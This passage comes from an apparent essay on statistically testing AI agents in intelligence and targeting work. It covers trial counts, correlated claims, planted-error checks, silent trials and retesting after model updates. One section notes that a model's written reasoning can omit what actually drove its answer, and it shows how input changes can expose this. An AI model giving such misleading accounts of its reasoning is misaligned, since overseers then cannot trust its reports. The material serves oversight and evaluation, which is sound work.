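(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

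No failures in 300 trials therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials, and even a few failures raise the number considerably:

| Failures in the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

Before testing begins, testers have to set the number of trials and the number of failures they will accept. If they keep adding trials until the record looks good enough, they will approve too many bad agents.

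A test that allows no failures can also reject good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1%, ten times lower than a 1% limit, would fail at least once in 300 trials about 26% of the time. A larger test that allows a few failures would reject fewer such agents but cost more.

The trials must also include enough cases where the dangerous error can happen, which in the target-list example means civilian sites. If testers pick 300 sites and 30 of them are civilian, a test with no errors shows only that the agent wrongly confirms fewer than about 9.5% of civilian sites. They need 300 civilian sites to lower that limit to 1%.

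Counting claims instead of cases produces impressive totals that can mean much less. The claims in one report tend to be right or wrong together, since a single misread document can affect several of them. Statisticians measure this with the within-report correlation, which is 0 if the claims are unrelated and 1 if they all stand or fall together. The effective number of claims is:

effective number = total claims ÷ (1 + (claims per report − 1) × correlation)

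For 3,000 claims from 100 reports, with 30 claims in each and a correlation of 0.2, that is:

3,000 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.2) = 3,000 ÷ 6.8 ≈ 441

If 5% of the 3,000 claims were unsupported, treating them as independent would put the true rate between 4.2% and 5.8%. With an effective sample size of 441, the range is about 3% to 7%.

Checking more claims in the same reports would barely help. At this correlation, 100 reports can never count as more than 500 independent claims (100 ÷ 0.2), however long they are. Checking ten claims from each of 300 reports would still mean 3,000 checks, but they would count as about 1,070 independent claims. The correlation of 0.2 is an illustration, and testers should estimate the actual correlation from their own results.

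The same applies to repeated runs and altered versions of a case. Fifty cases in six versions make 300 runs, but they cover only 50 situations. A test drawn entirely from one crisis, like the forecasts about the Iran war, has a similar weakness, which can't be detected with a formula.

Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 relevant cases without a failure, which few agencies could assemble. For decisions that need such a low rate, testing the agent can't be enough, so the agency has to add checks that use different evidence, such as a new satellite image of every site.

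### Analysts with and without the agent

In most planned uses, an analyst will work with the agent, so testers should randomly assign analysts to work with or without it, and compare analysts alone, the agent alone, and analysts with the agent on the same cases. Analysts may catch the agent's mistakes, but automation bias could also lead them to accept errors they would not have made themselves. The combination can then do worse than the better of the two alone.

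A direct way to measure how well analysts catch the agent's errors is to plant known errors in some of its drafts and count how many the analysts find. The analysts should have the same amount of time as they would at work. A reviewer who finds most errors in an hour might find very few in five minutes, so a trial that allows more time could overstate how many errors analysts would catch in practice.

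Such experiments have to be fairly large. Suppose analysts alone reach the right conclusion in 80% of cases, and the testers want to detect a rise to 90% with the agent's help. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 200 assessments in each of the three groups, or 600 in all. They need more if each analyst writes several, because one person's assessments tend to resemble each other.

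The error rate of the group without AI is also the standard the agent has to beat. If analysts alone get 5% of cases wrong and analysts using the agent get 2% wrong, waiting for a perfect agent would mean accepting more errors in the meantime, and Ratcliffe's warning against making "perfect the enemy of good" would be right. Neither side of the argument can know whether this is the case until someone measures the analysts' own error rate.

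To check for the slow erosion that concerns Edmondson, testers could retest analysts after a year of working with the agent, using new cases that they handle without it. A fall in their scores would suggest that they had lost some ability to catch the agent's mistakes. The test would also need analysts who had not used the agent, in case scores had changed for another reason.

### What visible reasoning can show

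Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an agent's record also contains its searches and notes. Reviewers should read all of this because it can show that the agent misread a date or never searched for an obvious alternative.

A model's written reasoning is also model output, and it may leave out what determined the answer. In the hospital merger test, the wording of the request affected which method a model chose, yet each method could look defensible. A model can also produce a tidy argument for an answer that came from its training data. A reader who finds the argument convincing has learned that the conclusion is defensible, which is useful, but not necessarily how the model reached it.

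Testers can check an agent's stated reasoning by changing its inputs. If the agent cites an intercept as decisive, they can remove it, along with any other documents that make the same point, and run the agent again several times. If the agent reaches the same conclusion with the same confidence, the intercept was not decisive. Testers can also change something the reasoning never mentions, such as the customer's name. If the conclusion changes in response, it depends on something missing from the stated reasoning.

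### Trial use without effect on decisions

An agent that passes these tests still needs a silent trial, in which it works on live cases while analysts do their jobs as usual and nobody involved in the decision sees its output. The testers date and seal each report, then later compare it with the analysts' assessment and with events. As in a live forecasting tournament, the answers cannot leak into the test. The trial also uses real collected intelligence, which is messy in ways that invented cases are not.

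When the agent and the analysts disagree, the analysts are sometimes wrong, so reviewers who don't know which assessment came from the agent should settle these cases, using new evidence if possible. They should also examine a random sample of cases in which the agent and the analysts agreed, since both may have relied on the same outdated record, like the one for the Minab site.

The trial's length depends on how often relevant cases arise. An office that handles 20 cases a day would need 15 working days for 300 cases and 150 for 3,000. If only one case in ten could produce the dangerous error, the trial would take 150 or 1,500 days instead. The rarest and most serious errors will therefore seldom appear in a silent trial, so the constructed cases have to cover them.

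### Retesting after each change

The results apply only to the version of the system that was tested. A new model may be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled well. Analysts who have learned where the old model goes wrong would then look for errors in the wrong places. A new search engine, a rewritten instruction or a different model for summarising documents can have the same effect.

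The White House memo makes this problem more urgent because it directs agencies to adopt the newest models quickly. It also partly addresses the problem by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency could require new testing before approving a change. According to the law firm Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the memo's principles will probably become requirements in government contracts, which could also require suppliers to give notice of changes and keep the old version running.

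For a minor change, testers can run both versions on the same sealed cases and examine every case where the answers differ. For a new model, they should repeat the main tests. If that takes 150 days and a better model comes out every three months, the agency will never be using the newest model in its most dangerous work. That is a real disadvantage, but it is usually worth accepting when a decision is irreversible.

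### Is this too slow?

Someone who shares Ratcliffe's view could object that a rival will not wait while an agency runs 3,000 test cases. How strong this objection is for a given use depends mostly on whether the agency can notice and undo a mistake.

Triage is the easiest case because, if an agent only decides the order in which analysts read reports and deletes nothing, an analyst can go back to a report it ranked too low. The agency can start using the agent after a fairly small test and keep checking it during use. Suppose the agent puts 10,000 reports in the unread pile. If analysts read a random 300 and found none important, they could be 95% confident that the pile held fewer than about 100 important reports. If even 100 would be too many, they would have to read a larger sample.

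A missile strike is at the other extreme. Nobody can reverse it, and the mistake may come to light only after people have died. "Course correct as we go" offers nothing to those people, so most of the evidence has to come first. The amount of testing can rise in stages between the two:

| Use | If the agent is wrong | Evidence before use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering reports for analysts to read | Analysts read something late | A few hundred cases, then regular samples from the unread pile |
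| Drafting text that an analyst checks against the sources | The error reaches the reader if the analyst misses it | Claim checks, planted errors, and a comparison with analysts working alone |
| Giving a decision-maker a judgment | It may shape a decision before anyone corrects it | All of the above, plus calibration, altered collections, opposite requests and a silent trial |
| Confirming a target for attack | People may die | Thousands of relevant cases, plus current evidence from another source for every target |

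The boundaries depend on the circumstances. A triage mistake can't be undone if the unread report warned of an attack the next day, so an office that handles urgent warnings needs stricter tests than one that studies long-term trends. A draft that an analyst is supposed to check also belongs in a stricter row if the analyst has no time to check it.

The evidence needed also depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An agency could introduce an agent sooner if the agent can only delay a strike, by reporting that a listed base now seems to be a school, and cannot add or approve targets. A false alarm would delay the attack while someone checked a recent image. Delay can also lead to deaths when the target is a missile launcher about to fire, so commanders would need a quick way to overrule the agent and a record of each time they did.
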